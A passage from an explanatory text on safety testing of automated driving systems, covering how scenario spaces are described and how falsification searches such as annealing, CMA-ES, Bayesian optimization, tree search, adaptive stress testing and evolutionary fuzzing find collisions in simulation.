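These counts determine which search methods are practical. The simplest method is a grid, which tries every combination of a set of values for each parameter. With ten values each, three parameters need 1,000 runs, or just under three hours at 10 s per run, and ten parameters need ten billion. Even a grid small enough to run can miss what lies between its points. *Clustering-based Criticality Analysis for Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) cites a study in which a grid missed scenarios more critical than any it had simulated. In the pedestrian example, a grid of 10, 20 and 30 m gaps in clear air finds one collision, at 7.1 m/s, but misses the 12 m gap, where the car hits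 the pedestrian at 12.7 m/s.

No search can find a failure that depends on a parameter the tester left out. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 5 m/s², it collides in clear air at gaps of up to 27 m instead of 23.4 m. A tester who varies only fog and gap would pass the car at 25 m. Checklists reduce the risk of leaving out a parameter. *Description of Corner Cases in Automated Driving* (2021) describes the PEGASUS project's model, which sorts everything that can vary into six layers: the road itself, traffic infrastructure such as signs, temporary changes such as roadworks, moving objects, the environment including weather, and digital information such as maps.

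### Writing the space down as a program

Scenic is a programming language for describing such spaces. It is *probabilistic*, meaning that a program can contain random values, and *Scenic* (2020) defines a complete program's meaning as a probability distribution over scenes. The excerpt below describes the pedestrian example but omits the map, the van and the lines that pass the fog value to the simulator.

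```
model scenic.simulators.carla.model

param FOG = VerifaiRange(0, 1)
param GAP = VerifaiRange(5, 60)

behavior StepOut(gap):
    while (distance from self to ego) > gap:
        wait
    do WalkForwardBehavior(speed=1.5)

lane = Uniform(*network.lanes)
spot = new OrientedPoint on lane.centerline
ego = new Car following roadDirection from spot for -70

new Pedestrian right of spot by 2.4,
    facing 90 deg relative to spot.heading,
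    with regionContainedIn None,
    with behavior StepOut(globalParameters.GAP)

require (distance to intersection) > 100
```

The first line selects the objects and behaviours for CARLA, a driving simulator. `ego` is the car under test, which starts 70 m before the crossing point. The behaviour `StepOut` makes the pedestrian wait until the car is close enough and then walk. It follows the example in Scenic's *Dynamic Scenarios* guide, where a parked car pulls out as the tested car approaches. At 1.5 m/s, the pedestrian enters a path 2.4 m wide after about 0.8 s and leaves it after about 2.4 s. The program measures the straight-line distance from the pedestrian to the car, which is slightly longer than the distance along the road.

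Scenic also has a built-in `CrossingBehavior` for a different problem. It keeps adjusting the pedestrian's speed so that the pedestrian and the car arrive at the same time. This prevents closed-loop drift but makes the pedestrian harder to avoid, because the car can no longer let the pedestrian cross first by slowing down a little.

The `require` line sets a condition on the whole scene. Scenic draws scenes at random and discards any that fail the condition. Neurohr and colleagues note that this process might never find a valid scene. In the excerpt, Scenic also draws the lane and the crossing point at random, so the same fog and gap can lead to a safe stop on a straight road and a collision on a bend, unless the tester fixes the location or adds it to the search.

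If the tester had written `Range(0, 1)` for the fog, Scenic would draw every density with equal probability. `TruncatedNormal`, also listed in Scenic's *Distributions Reference*, could make light fog more common than thick fog. With `VerifaiRange`, the density is chosen by VerifAI, a testing toolkit for systems with learned components (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, *VERIFAI*, 2019). According to *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), VerifAI takes the space from a Scenic program or a list of ranges, searches it at random or with an optimization method, and records every violation in a table.

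OpenSCENARIO DSL, a standard from 2022, instead describes abstract scenarios, where an engineer writes what has to happen and software works out how. In an overtaking scenario, for example, one car starts 10 to 20 m behind another in the same lane, is in the lane to the left a little later, and ends up 5 to 10 m ahead in the original lane. The engineer doesn't have to specify when the car changes lanes or how fast it drives.

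An abstract scenario can be much shorter to write than a logical one. If a car ahead may brake or not brake in each of $n$ seconds, one short rule covers all $2^n$ possibilities, while a logical scenario needs $n$ parameters. But generating runs from an abstract scenario is harder. Neurohr and colleagues report that drawing thousands of settings from a logical scenario usually takes seconds, whereas an abstract scenario requires a solver, and for some logics no algorithm can always find a solution.

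In *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with ROADLOGIC* (2026), Bartocci, Gambi and colleagues present RoadLogic, which they believe is the first open-source tool that turns OpenSCENARIO DSL descriptions into simulations. It divides the road into cells one metre long and one lane wide, then uses a logic solver to search for a plan that moves each vehicle from cell to cell and meets the description. A motion planner drives the vehicles along the plan in a simulator, and a monitor rejects any run that departs from the description.

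In Bartocci and colleagues' first experiment, RoadLogic produced ten runs for each of seven descriptions, and all 70 matched. But the runs were very similar, because the solver usually made a new plan by changing the last step of the previous one. When the researchers drew values such as the starting distances at random before calling the solver, the runs varied much more, but some attempts failed the monitor or ran out of time. RoadLogic's built-in rules also forbid vehicles from stopping once they are moving, so its plans could not include the emergency stop in the pedestrian example.

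### What makes a scenario fair

Ranges that are too wide produce collisions that no driver could avoid by braking. In clear air, a car at 15 m/s needs 16.1 m to stop even if it brakes the instant the pedestrian appears, and it passes ahead of the pedestrian only if the gap is below 12 m. Between 12 and 16.1 m, it can avoid a collision only by swerving or speeding up. About a third of the clear-air counterexamples have gaps in this range. Since falsification stops at the first counterexample, a search can easily end on one of these and report nothing that an engineer could fix.

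Searching too narrow a range misses real failures. If the tester had stopped at a fog density of 0.8, just before the band of collisions starts to widen, they might have concluded that fog doesn't matter. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) identifies a general form of this problem. A manufacturer describes in words the conditions in which the car should work, engineers translate that description into ranges, and mismatches between the description and the ranges are a major source of gaps in the specification.

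Testers use several rules to keep a search space fair, and the most basic is that scenarios must be physically possible. *SPHINX* (Do, Cao and colleagues, 2026) accepts a generated scenario only if no vehicles overlap at the start, the simulator can run it to the end, and every vehicle's movement respects limits on braking, steering and tyre grip.

Do and colleagues also require other road users to obey traffic law, so that they can attribute a collision to the tested car. This rule excludes many real dangers, since people do run red lights and step out where they shouldn't. Rong and colleagues include a driver who runs a red light as one of their six scenario types. Do and colleagues also apply their rule inconsistently. They require other vehicles to keep to their direction of travel, but one of their five types of test scene is a wrong-way driver.

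A third rule compares the car with a competent driver. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, uses a competent and careful human driver as its benchmark. The result depends heavily on how the tester models that driver. A reference driver who reacts in 1 s and brakes as hard as the car needs 31.1 m to stop from 15 m/s, and would hit the pedestrian at gaps from 12 to 29.1 m. That would excuse almost every clear-air collision in the example, except those between 11.7 and 12 m, which the car causes by braking. But a careful driver might slow to 30 km/h before passing a parked van, and could then stop in 13.3 m. By that standard, most of the same collisions are failures. Thick fog is a clearer case. At a sighting distance of 15 m, the car could stop in time if it drove no faster than 11.4 m/s, so a collision at 15 m/s is a fair finding. Some methods automate the comparison by running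 a rule-based expert through each scenario and discarding those in which the expert also crashes.

The last rule is that settings must be plausible given recorded traffic. The tester fits a probability model $p(x)$ to recorded driving and accepts only settings with $p(x)$ above some threshold. This removes bizarre combinations that are physically possible and legal, but it also removes rare events, which are often what the tester is looking for. Rong and colleagues describe the same tension in traffic models learned from data, which favour ordinary behaviour.

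Even in a fair scenario, it can be unclear who caused a violation. Chang and colleagues found an example when comparing their ranking of driving rules with human judgments. Several pedestrians walked up close to the car, and the ranking favoured an evasive move such as a lane change. Most annotators wanted the car to hold its course because the pedestrians had caused the problem. Chang and colleagues suggest separating violations that the car starts from those that others start.

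### Scenario spaces and perturbation sets

In adversarial training, the fairness rule is that the correct label stays the same throughout the perturbation set $S$. A trainer who allows rotations of up to 180° turns a handwritten 6 into a 9 and then penalizes the network for reading it correctly. A scenario space, where the right behaviour varies, needs a weaker condition, that for every setting $x$ there is some way of driving that meets the specification:

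$$\text{perturbation set:}\;\; \text{label}(z+\delta) = y \;\;\text{for all } \delta \in S, \qquad \text{scenario space } X\text{:}\;\; \text{for all } x \in X \text{ there is a driver } \pi \text{ with } f_\pi(x) \in \psi,$$

where $f_\pi(x)$ is the run that results when $\pi$ drives.

The usual perturbation set in adversarial training limits how far each pixel value may move. This set is a *convex* box with many dimensions, meaning that the point halfway between any two members is also a member. Rotations, fog and lighting are closer to scenario parameters. One number, such as an angle, determines the whole change, so the possible images form a curve through the space of all images.

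That curve is usually not convex. For example, if an image has three pixels in a row and one bright pixel that can shift, the images $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$ are both allowed, but their average $(0.5,0,0.5)$ has two dim pixels, which no shift can produce. The same is true of rotations, since averaging two rotated copies of a photograph gives a double exposure.

In fog, a pixel with brightness $z$ that shows an object at distance $d$ becomes $z e^{-\beta d} + a(1 - e^{-\beta d})$, where $\beta$ is the density of the fog and $a$ its brightness. If an object at 10 m keeps half its contrast, an object at 20 m keeps a quarter. Averaging a clear image with a completely fogged one leaves both objects at half contrast, which no single density produces, so the set of foggy images isn't convex. A cruder fog effect that blends every pixel equally with grey would produce images along a straight line,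 which is a convex set. Dimming the whole image also gives a straight line, but moving the sun doesn't, because the shadows move too.

Scenario spaces have the same mixture of properties. The parameters form a simple box, such as all $w$ from 0 to 1 and all $g$ from 5 to 60 m, so a search can stay inside it by clipping out-of-range values. The simulator's runs and camera images form a complicated curved set, and the set of counterexamples can be non-convex even in the parameters. In the pedestrian example, the car fails at a gap of 22 m in clear air and at 32 m in the thickest fog, but it stops safely halfway between, at a fog density of 0.5 and a gap of 27 m.

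### Scenarios from crash reports and language models

Writing scenarios and ranges by hand is slow, and people tend to write down the dangers they already know. Several groups now use language models for this step.

SPHINX builds scenarios around the weaknesses of one driving network. As the network drives in simulation, the software records which parts of the image influenced it, how much its commands varied over repeated passes, and how abruptly they changed. A vision-language model turns suspicious stretches of driving into a written diagnosis, such as late braking for a stationary bus. A language model then plans a scenario that should provoke the same mistake, and the software repairs or rejects plans that fail the fairness tests. Unlike black-box falsification, this requires access to the network's internals.

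After retraining on SPHINX's scenarios, four driving networks completed between 86% and 93% of the test scenes without an infraction, on average across the types of scene. The same networks completed 58% to 70% after retraining on scenarios from LLM-Attacker, another method that uses language models, and 22% to 37% before any retraining. The test scenes came from all the compared methods, including SPHINX, which may favour it. These results come from a preprint by Do and colleagues, who did not compare SPHINX with hand-set ranges, so the size of any gain over hand-set ranges is unknown.

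Chang and colleagues' benchmark allows a more direct comparison. For ordinary traffic, they listed manoeuvres and positions by hand. Two other vehicles and a pedestrian gave 3,232 combinations, from which an algorithm picked 100 that differed as much as possible. For dangerous traffic, they had a language model write a Scenic program from a summary of each autonomous-vehicle collision report published by California's Department of Motor Vehicles. Each program took about 30 s to generate and usually needed only minor corrections by a person.

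They then compared the error values of their two driving programs, rescaled to run from 0 (no rules broken) to 1 (all rules broken). In scenarios without pedestrians or cyclists, the path-following program averaged 0.47 on the crash-report scenarios and 0.13 on the hand-listed ones, while the learned program averaged 0.25 and 0.13. In scenarios with pedestrians or cyclists, the path-following program averaged 0.27 and 0.12, and the learned program averaged 0.11 and 0.16. Crash reports therefore produced harder tests in three of the four comparisons, though only 27 of the 227 scenarios came from them. The reports also cover only the kinds of accident that autonomous vehicles have already had on California's roads.

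## Searching without gradients

Once a tester has a parameter space and a score, a program chooses which settings to simulate next. A black-box search has no gradient to follow and uses only the scores of completed runs. The methods below differ in how much they learn from earlier runs and in the simulator access they need. Some need only a final score, while others must be able to pause a run, return to an earlier moment or read the vehicles' positions.

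The pedestrian example can show how they behave. Suppose the tester limits the gap $g$ to between 24 and 60 m, so that the car can always stop in clear air, and lets the fog $w$ vary from 0 to 1. Every setting with $w$ below 0.81 then lies on the plateau, where the score is exactly 1. The score is negative only when $w$ exceeds about 0.816 and $g$ is short enough. These counterexamples make up 3.9% of the space, which is the *falsifying volume*. A further 8% has a positive score below 1, and 7% has a score above 1. The plateau takes up the remaining 81%.

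### Random and evenly spread samples

Uniform sampling draws every setting at random and ignores the scores. It needs nothing from the simulator except a verdict, and the runs can go in parallel. If counterexamples fill a share $p$ of the space, the number of runs that finds at least one with 95% probability is

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

For $p = 0.039$ this gives 76 runs, and the first counterexample takes 26 runs on average. The plateau doesn't affect these numbers, but they grow as failures become rarer. At $p = 0.0001$ the formula gives about 30,000 runs, which would take three and a half days at 10 s each.

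Low-discrepancy sequences spread points more evenly than random sampling, which leaves clumps and gaps. Corso and colleagues describe *star discrepancy*, which measures how far any region's share of the points differs from its share of the volume. In the Halton sequence, a common choice, the first parameter is found by writing the run's number in base 2, reversing the digits and putting them after "0.". The second is found the same way in base 3. Run 7 is 111 in base 2 and 21 in base 3, so the two values are 0.111 in base 2, or 0.875, and 0.12 in base 3, or 5/9. In the pedestrian example, this gives a fog of 0.875 and a gap of 44 m, and the car passes safely behind the pedestrian.

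Run 15 is the first counterexample, with a fog of 0.9375 and a gap of 33.3 m. The score is −0.005, so the car arrives 0.005 seconds before the pedestrian leaves its path. Finding it on run 15 is partly luck, and such a marginal collision might not occur in a slightly different simulation. Even spacing also helps less as parameters are added, for the same reason that grids become impractical.

### Simulated annealing

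Simulated annealing walks through the space and uses the score to decide whether to keep each step. From the current setting $x$ it proposes a nearby setting $x'$ and simulates it. If $x'$ is a counterexample, the search ends. Otherwise it moves to $x'$ with probability

$$\exp\big(-\beta\,(c' - c)\big),$$

where $c$ and $c'$ are the scores of the current and proposed settings. When the proposal scores lower, the expression exceeds 1 and the search always moves. When it scores higher, the search sometimes moves anyway, which lets it climb out of a dip that contains no counterexample. The number $\beta$ usually grows during the search, so that bad moves become rarer.

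The table shows a search with $\beta = 5$ that starts at a fog of 0.9 and a gap of 45 m, where the score is 0.86. The proposals and random draws are invented, but the scores come from the example's formulas.

| Proposal | Fog $w$ | Gap $g$ | Score | Chance of moving | Random draw | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 41 m | 0.48 | 1 | – | Moves |
| 2 | 0.88 | 44 m | 0.86 | 0.15 | 0.63 | Stays at proposal 1 |
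| 3 | 0.97 | 43 m | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.35 | Moves, although the score is worse |
| 4 | 0.93 | 37 m | 0.25 | 1 | – | Moves |
| 5 | 0.96 | 32 m | −0.13 | – | – | Counterexample, a collision at 9.7 m/s |

About four in five random starts land on the plateau. From one such start, at a fog of 0.4 and a gap of 45 m, the search accepts every proposal that stays on the plateau because the score is the same, so it wanders at random. It may also reject a step off the plateau. Stepping to a fog of 0.83 at a gap of 45 m raises the score to 1.22, which the search accepts with a probability of one third. At a gap of 60 m, the score rises to 2.22 and the probability falls to 0.2%. The score drops at the edge only at shorter gaps, for example to 0.22 at 30 m.

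The extra term for stopping short, set at 0.05 per metre, removes most of the plateau. At a gap of 45 m, the score then falls from 1.92 at a fog of 0.4 to 1.47 at 0.6 and 1.02 at 0.8. But the term creates a trap at the 24 m limit, where the car stops 0.4 m short in any fog up to 0.8 and the score stays at 1.02. Counterexamples begin just beyond this flat strip, but the search has to cross it by chance.

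The search also depends on how it proposes steps. A common choice is to draw them from a bell curve around the current setting and adjust its width according to how many proposals are accepted. Near the limits of the parameter space, many of these proposals fall outside it. Corso and colleagues describe a method called *hit and run*, which picks a random direction, calculates how far it can move that way without breaking a limit, and picks a point within that range. A parameter close to its limit shortens the step for all the others, so a later version chooses a separate step length for each parameter.

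Simulated annealing needs only a score from the simulator, but it runs simulations one at a time and uses little information from earlier runs. If the simulator is random, a scenario that scores well by chance can also keep the search in a poor region of the parameter space.

### CMA-ES

The covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy, or CMA-ES, moves a cloud of samples instead of a single point. It keeps a centre, an overall step size and a covariance matrix that describes the shape of the cloud. Each round has four steps:

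1. Draw several settings from a bell curve with the current centre, size and shape.
2. Simulate them and rank them by score.
3. Move the centre to a weighted average of the best ones.
4. Stretch the cloud along the directions that led to good scores, and enlarge the step size if recent moves of the centre point the same way or shrink it if they cancel out.

Suppose the first four proposals in the annealing table were samples drawn around the same starting point. Averaging the best three (proposals 4, 1 and 3) with equal weights moves the centre from a fog of 0.9 and a gap of 45 m to 0.95 and 40.3 m. All three combined thicker fog with a shorter gap, so the sampling distribution stretches in that direction, and the next round samples closer to the collisions. A tester would first rescale both parameters to the same range, since a step of 1 is a much larger change in fog than in a gap measured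 in metres.

By default, CMA-ES draws 6 samples per round for two parameters and 17 for eighty, and the simulations within a round can run in parallel. It uses only the ranking of the scores, so multiplying every score by a thousand does not affect the search. The scale problem remains, however, because it arises inside the formula, before the ranking. On a plateau, all samples tie and the centre of the search distribution drifts. The covariance matrix also takes many simulations to learn in high dimensions, since it has 3 separate entries for two parameters and 3,240 for eighty.

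Nelder-Mead, another method that falsification tools use without modification, keeps a small triangle of settings (or its equivalent in more dimensions) and repeatedly replaces the worst corner. It searches only locally, so the tools restart it from new random points.

### Learning a stand-in for the simulator

When a run takes minutes, it pays to think longer about which one to do next. Bayesian optimization fits a *surrogate model*, a cheap approximation of the score, to the runs so far. The usual surrogate is a Gaussian process, which gives a predicted score $\mu(x)$ for every untried setting and an uncertainty $\sigma(x)$ that grows with distance from the settings already simulated. An *acquisition rule* turns the two numbers into a choice. One such rule picks the setting with the lowest value of

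$$\mu(x) - \kappa\,\sigma(x),$$

where $\kappa$ controls how much the search values uncertainty.

Suppose $\kappa = 2$ and the search has two candidates. The model predicts a score of 0.5 for the first, with an uncertainty of 0.1, and 0.9 for the second, with an uncertainty of 0.6. The rule gives 0.3 and −0.3, so the search simulates the second, although its predicted score is higher. This makes sense for falsification because, under the model, the second candidate has a 7% chance of a negative score and the first has practically none. The program then adds the true score to its data, refits the model and chooses again.

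Noise in the score is less of a problem here than in annealing, because the model can treat each score as an uncertain measurement. *An active learning approach to the falsification of black box cyber-physical systems* applies a closely related method to inputs that vary over time, and reports that it considerably reduced the number of simulations on an automotive benchmark.

Gaussian processes scale badly, however, because the time to fit one grows with the cube of the number of runs, and in many dimensions almost every untried setting is far from all the data. Corso and colleagues describe two responses. One, called SOAR, keeps a rough model of the whole space and detailed models of promising regions, and leaves a region when the scores there stop improving. The other searches a random low-dimensional slice of the space. The usual models also handle sudden jumps in the score poorly, because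 they assume that nearby settings have similar scores. In the pedestrian example with a 60 m gap, the score jumps from 1 to about 2.7 at the point where the car can no longer stop.

*Surrogate refinement* replaces the simulator with a fast approximation for most of the search. ARIsTEO, a tool built for models that are slow to simulate, runs the real model a few times and fits an approximation to the recorded inputs and outputs. It then runs an ordinary falsification search on the approximation and tests the best candidate on the real model. If the real run breaks the specification, the search ends. Otherwise, the tool adds that run to its data, refits the approximation and searches again.

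If a real run takes an hour and an approximate one takes a second, a thousand approximate runs add only about 17 minutes to each real run. How much this helps depends on how accurate the approximation is. A false alarm uses one real run and improves the approximation. A missed failure is worse, because the search won't try settings there and so never collects the data that would correct the mistake.

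### Choosing disturbances during the run

All the methods so far fix the whole input before the run begins. The search becomes hard when the input changes every second, because the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with the length of the run. Other methods choose each disturbance, such as a change in the pedestrian's pace, based on how the run has gone so far.

*Rapidly exploring random trees*, or RRTs, come from robot path planning. The tree starts with the initial state of the simulation, which in the pedestrian example could be the positions and speeds of the car and the pedestrian. In each round, the program picks a random target state, for instance the car 10 m away with the pedestrian in the middle of the lane, and finds the nearest state in the tree. It tries a few disturbances from there, keeps the one that gets closest to the target and adds the resulting state to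 the tree. Random targets make the tree grow towards parts of the state space that the search hasn't reached. The search ends when a branch reaches a failure state.

An RRT reuses the beginning of a run for many different endings, but the program has to read the simulator's state and return to it. If the simulator can't load a saved state, the program can replay the same disturbances from the start, provided the simulator is deterministic. An RRT also needs a distance to find the nearest state, and Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adaptive Stress Testing* that it is unclear which distance to use when the state mixes variables of different types and scales. Many random targets may also be unreachable, such as a car that is stationary one metre after driving at full speed. The tree then keeps growing from the same few states at the edge of what is reachable. One remedy adds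 a penalty to a state's distance each time that state fails to produce a new branch.

Research on RRTs for falsification continues. Elimelech and colleagues use RRT-type planners to build test environments step by step, extending partial simulations instead of starting each test afresh. In their experiments on an obstacle-avoiding car with a neural-network controller, this method outperformed the alternatives they tried. The method can use knowledge of the system but doesn't require it.

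*Multiple shooting* simulates many short segments from scattered starting states. It joins two segments when one ends in the same grid cell where the other starts, and looks for a chain from the initial state to a failure. The chain has small jumps where segments join, so the program simulates its disturbances again as one continuous run. If that run doesn't fail, the program makes the grid finer around the chain and tries again. The method needs a simulator that can start from arbitrary states.

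*Las Vegas tree search* builds the input one piece at a time. It first tries long pieces at extreme values, such as full throttle held for many seconds, and tries finer variations later. It abandons a branch once the score's lower bound shows that the partial run can no longer end in a violation. The method is likely to work well when failures need a simple, extreme input, but not when they need precise timing.

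*Monte Carlo tree search* also builds a tree, but the branches are disturbances and the search keeps an average reward for each. A round follows promising branches down the tree, adds a new disturbance at the end, finishes the run with random disturbances, and updates the averages along the branch. At each fork it takes the disturbance $x$ with the highest value of

$$Q(s,x) + k_{\text{ex}}\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s,x)}},$$

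where $Q(s,x)$ is the average reward, $N(s)$ counts the visits to the fork, $N(s,x)$ counts how often the search chose $x$ there, and $k_{\text{ex}}$ sets the weight of exploration. Suppose a pedestrian who keeps walking has earned an average of −1.0 in 92 tries, and one who hesitates has earned −1.5 in 8 tries. With $k_{\text{ex}} = 1$ the values are −0.78 and −0.74, so the search tries hesitation again, despite its lower average.

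When disturbances are continuous, the search could try a new one on every visit and never learn much about any of them. *Progressive widening* allows a new disturbance at a node only while the number already tried there is below $a N^{b}$, where $N$ is the number of visits to the node. With $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0.85$, a node has about 25 branches after 100 visits, so the search has tried each one about four times on average.

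*Reinforcement learning* trains a policy that picks a disturbance for each state, instead of searching for a single sequence of disturbances. If there are only a few possible disturbances, a neural network can estimate the value of each. For continuous disturbances, a network outputs either the disturbance itself or the parameters of a distribution to sample it from. Many of these algorithms only need a simulator that can reset and step forward, and they can handle randomness that the tester doesn't control. However, training can take many runs, and Corso and colleagues say it is sometimes brittle. If the state is hidden, a network with memory can work from the disturbances it has chosen so far.

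A policy can also be useful after the search that produced it. *Algorithms for black-box safety validation* (Corso, 2021) reuses knowledge from earlier searches when developers change the system and must retest it. The thesis reports that this approach transferred better between tasks than the baseline methods in tests on a pedestrian crosswalk and a T-intersection.

### Adaptive stress testing

An adversary that controls every disturbance can nearly always cause a crash, for example by having an oncoming car swerve at the last moment. *Adaptive stress testing*, which Lee and colleagues set out in full in 2018, therefore looks for the most likely failure. With $p(x_t \mid s_t)$ as the probability density of disturbance $x_t$ in state $s_t$, it solves

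$$\max_{x_0,\dots,x_{T-1}} \; \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{such that the run ends in a failure.}$$

A reinforcement learner can't work with a product and a condition directly, so the method turns them into a reward for each step:

$$R = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run ends in a failure} \\ -d & \text{if the run ends without one} \\ \log p(x_t \mid s_t) & \text{at every earlier step.} \end{cases}$$

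Here $R_E$ is a fixed bonus of zero or more and $d$ is the *miss distance*, which measures how close the run came to failing. The learner adds up the rewards, and the sum of the log-probabilities is the logarithm of their product, so the most likely failure has the highest total reward among failures.

Suppose a pedestrian at each of three steps keeps walking with probability 0.6, slows with probability 0.3 or stops with probability 0.1. Walking twice and then stopping causes a collision, and so does slowing three times. The log probabilities of these two sequences sum to −3.32 and −3.61, so the first collision is more likely and scores higher. Walking at all three steps misses the car by 1 m. Its log probabilities sum to −1.53, and the penalty for the miss brings the total to −2.53. With a collision bonus of $R_E = 0$, this near miss would score higher than either collision. With $R_E =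 10$, both collisions score well above it. As Lee and colleagues note, the bonus has to be large enough to outweigh the low probability of a failure. If the tester can't measure the miss distance, a large fixed penalty can replace the distance-based one, but then the scores of safe runs differ only by their probability, and the search takes longer.

The method also works when the learner cannot see the simulator's state. The learner chooses a *seed*, a number that initializes the simulator's random number generator, and the simulator uses it to draw the disturbance. The simulator then returns the probability of that disturbance, whether a failure occurred and the miss distance. The same sequence of seeds always produces the same run, so Monte Carlo tree search can return to an earlier moment by replaying the seeds. The developers only need to make the simulator accept a seed at each step.

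Lee and colleagues applied this to ACAS X, a collision avoidance system, then still in development, that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They tested it as a compiled program whose internal state they couldn't see. A failure was a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The search always controlled the pilots' turns and airspeed, but it controlled their climbs and descents only when they had no instruction. Simulated pilots obeyed a first instruction after 5 s and later ones after 3 s.

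The method found near mid-air collisions in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft, with 2,000 search rounds each, and in 25 of 100 encounters between three aircraft, with 1,000 rounds each. Plain random simulation, given the same computing time as the method on the two-aircraft encounters, found none for any amount of time tested.

The starting positions came from a distribution that favours dangerous encounters, and the search picked the pilots' manoeuvres, so those 18 encounters don't mean that ACAS X failed 18% of the time. In random simulation of nearly six million encounters, a later version of ACAS X had near mid-air collisions in about 0.017%, compared with 0.022% for TCAS, the system it was to replace. The search may also have missed failures in the other 82 encounters, so they don't show that ACAS X was safe there.

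Many of the failures required unusual flying. In some, a pilot initially manoeuvred against the instruction, and in others an aircraft suddenly climbed or dived towards the other as they were about to pass. The simulator left out the early traffic warnings that make such behaviour even rarer in practice. A more useful failure involved three aircraft. ACAS X coordinated aircraft in pairs, and in rare cases all three received conflicting messages and the same instruction, so they flew towards each other without gaining vertical separation. The developers already knew of this problem and were working on it.

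The researchers then compared the two systems by running them side by side with the same seeds and rewarding the search for finding a failure in one but not the other. Across 2,700 starting positions, they found 28 runs from 10 positions in which only ACAS X failed, and 39 runs from 22 positions in which only TCAS failed. This agrees with other evidence that ACAS X is safer. ACAS X issues fewer unnecessary alerts by waiting longer, but the comparison also showed that it sometimes waits too long when aircraft are climbing or descending fast. In September 2018 the standards organization RTCA accepted ACAS X as the successor to TCAS.

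### Evolving the traffic around a car

Testers of complete driving systems often use *evolutionary search*. They keep a population of scenarios, combine and alter them, simulate the results, and select the most dangerous ones as parents for the next round. AV-Fuzzer is an early evolutionary tool for the open-source driving system Baidu Apollo. According to *Causality-aware Safety Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), it first uses a genetic algorithm to look for high-risk scenarios, then a local search to look for violations near them. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) states that AV-Fuzzer found more safety violations than random fuzzing and adaptive stress testing. MOSAT, a later tool, alters whole driving manoeuvres instead of single actions and pursues several objectives at once.

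Both tools favour scenarios in which vehicles come close to colliding. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Conflicts to Collisions* that this makes the search return to the same kind of crash. Nearly all the collisions they found in 100 consecutive search steps of AV-Fuzzer were of one type. The successor they propose first looks for *conflicts*, in which two vehicles reach the same place within 3 s of each other. Conflicts are much more common than near-collisions, and each could develop into a different crash.

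A scenario in their method lists a speed and an action for each second for every vehicle except the tested car. The action is to go straight or change to the left or right lane. Conflict search runs for five rounds. It looks for places that the tested car and another vehicle reach between 3 and 15 s apart, and speeds up or slows down the other vehicle by 1 m/s to bring the arrivals together. It also swaps vehicles between scenarios. Scenarios with more conflicts are more likely to become parents.

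The method then takes the scenario with the most conflicts into five rounds of collision search, where it makes smaller changes shortly before a conflict. With $N$ conflicts and arrival-time differences $\Delta t_i$, it maximizes

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(3 - \Delta t_i) + (3 - \Delta t_{\min}).$$

For three conflicts with differences of 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 s, the average term is 1.5 and the last term is 2.5, for a total of 4. The last term gives extra weight to the most dangerous conflict, while the average includes all three. If the tested car and another vehicle are in the same lane, the method alters the other vehicle only when it is in front, because a car hit from behind is unlikely to be at fault.

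Chen and colleagues tested Apollo 7.0 in the LGSVL simulator, on a straight road with two other vehicles. Each method had 1,600 search steps, and the table gives averages over three runs.

| Method | Collision types | Collisions | Steps to first collision | Steps to find all its types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 11 | 310 | 12 | 1,045 |
| MOSAT | 9 | 266 | 7 | 802 |
| AV-Fuzzer | 5 | 302 | 13 | 699 |

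The new method found twice as many types of collision as AV-Fuzzer, though both found almost the same number of collisions. Its lead over MOSAT was small, and MOSAT found its first collision sooner, so on these figures MOSAT would be better for a tester who needs only one counterexample. Chen and colleagues sorted the collisions into types themselves, by the vehicles' paths and actions, so the number of types also depends on how they defined them.

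The ablations removed one part of the method at a time. Without conflict search, the method found 7 types, and when its changes were also random, it found 4. On the full map with three other vehicles, the method found 13 types, compared with 11 for Legend, which uses a language model to build scenarios from accident reports. Legend found its first collision sooner, in 11 steps rather than 20.

Collision counts from different papers are hard to compare because the road, the vehicles and the driving system all affect how easily a crash occurs. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Naziri and Stocco, 2025) cites one collision per 20 simulations for AV-Fuzzer, while Chen and colleagues measured about one per five.

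Naziri and Stocco start from a finished run without a failure. Their tool, Foresee, finds near misses in the run and simulates variations of a short stretch around each, in which the nearest vehicle steers differently or is a different model. In the CARLA simulator, it exposed 129% more failures than picking the moments at random and found them 2.5 times as fast. Combining it with another tool, DriveFuzz, raised the number of failures found by up to 94%. Restarting mid-run is only approximate because Foresee saves each vehicle's position, direction and model, and has to end the short run at the nearest valid point on the map.

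Access to the code can also help an evolutionary search. In *SafePlanner*, Kim, Han and colleagues (2026) read Apollo's planning code to find which driving situations can follow one another, such as lane following and then an unprotected left turn, and used these transitions to build starting scenarios. In 20,635 tests they found 520 hazardous behaviours, including collisions and cars that got stuck. They traced these to 15 causes and patched four, after which the problems from those four disappeared. In *LLM-Based Semantic Modeling and Cooperative Evolutionary Fuzzing for Traffic Violation Scenario Generation*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) evolve scenarios that a language model derived from traffic laws.

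In most of these tools, the other vehicles follow a script that the search can change only between runs. According to *MARL-OT* (2025), this makes evolutionary methods slow to produce sequences of actions and limits how other vehicles interact with the tested car. *MARL-OT* instead trains several learners to control the traffic during a run, which brings back the simulator requirements of reinforcement learning.

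### Matching the method to the simulator

Four properties of a test narrow the choice of method. The numbers in this table are rules of thumb, and a tester who has the resources should try more than one method.

| Parameters | Cost of a run | Randomness in the simulator | Can the search return to an earlier state? | Favoured method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 | Seconds | None or little | Not needed | Uniform or Halton sampling |
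| Up to about 10 | Minutes | Moderate | Not needed | Bayesian optimization |
| About 10 to 100 | Seconds | None or little | Not needed | CMA-ES, or annealing if runs can't go in parallel |
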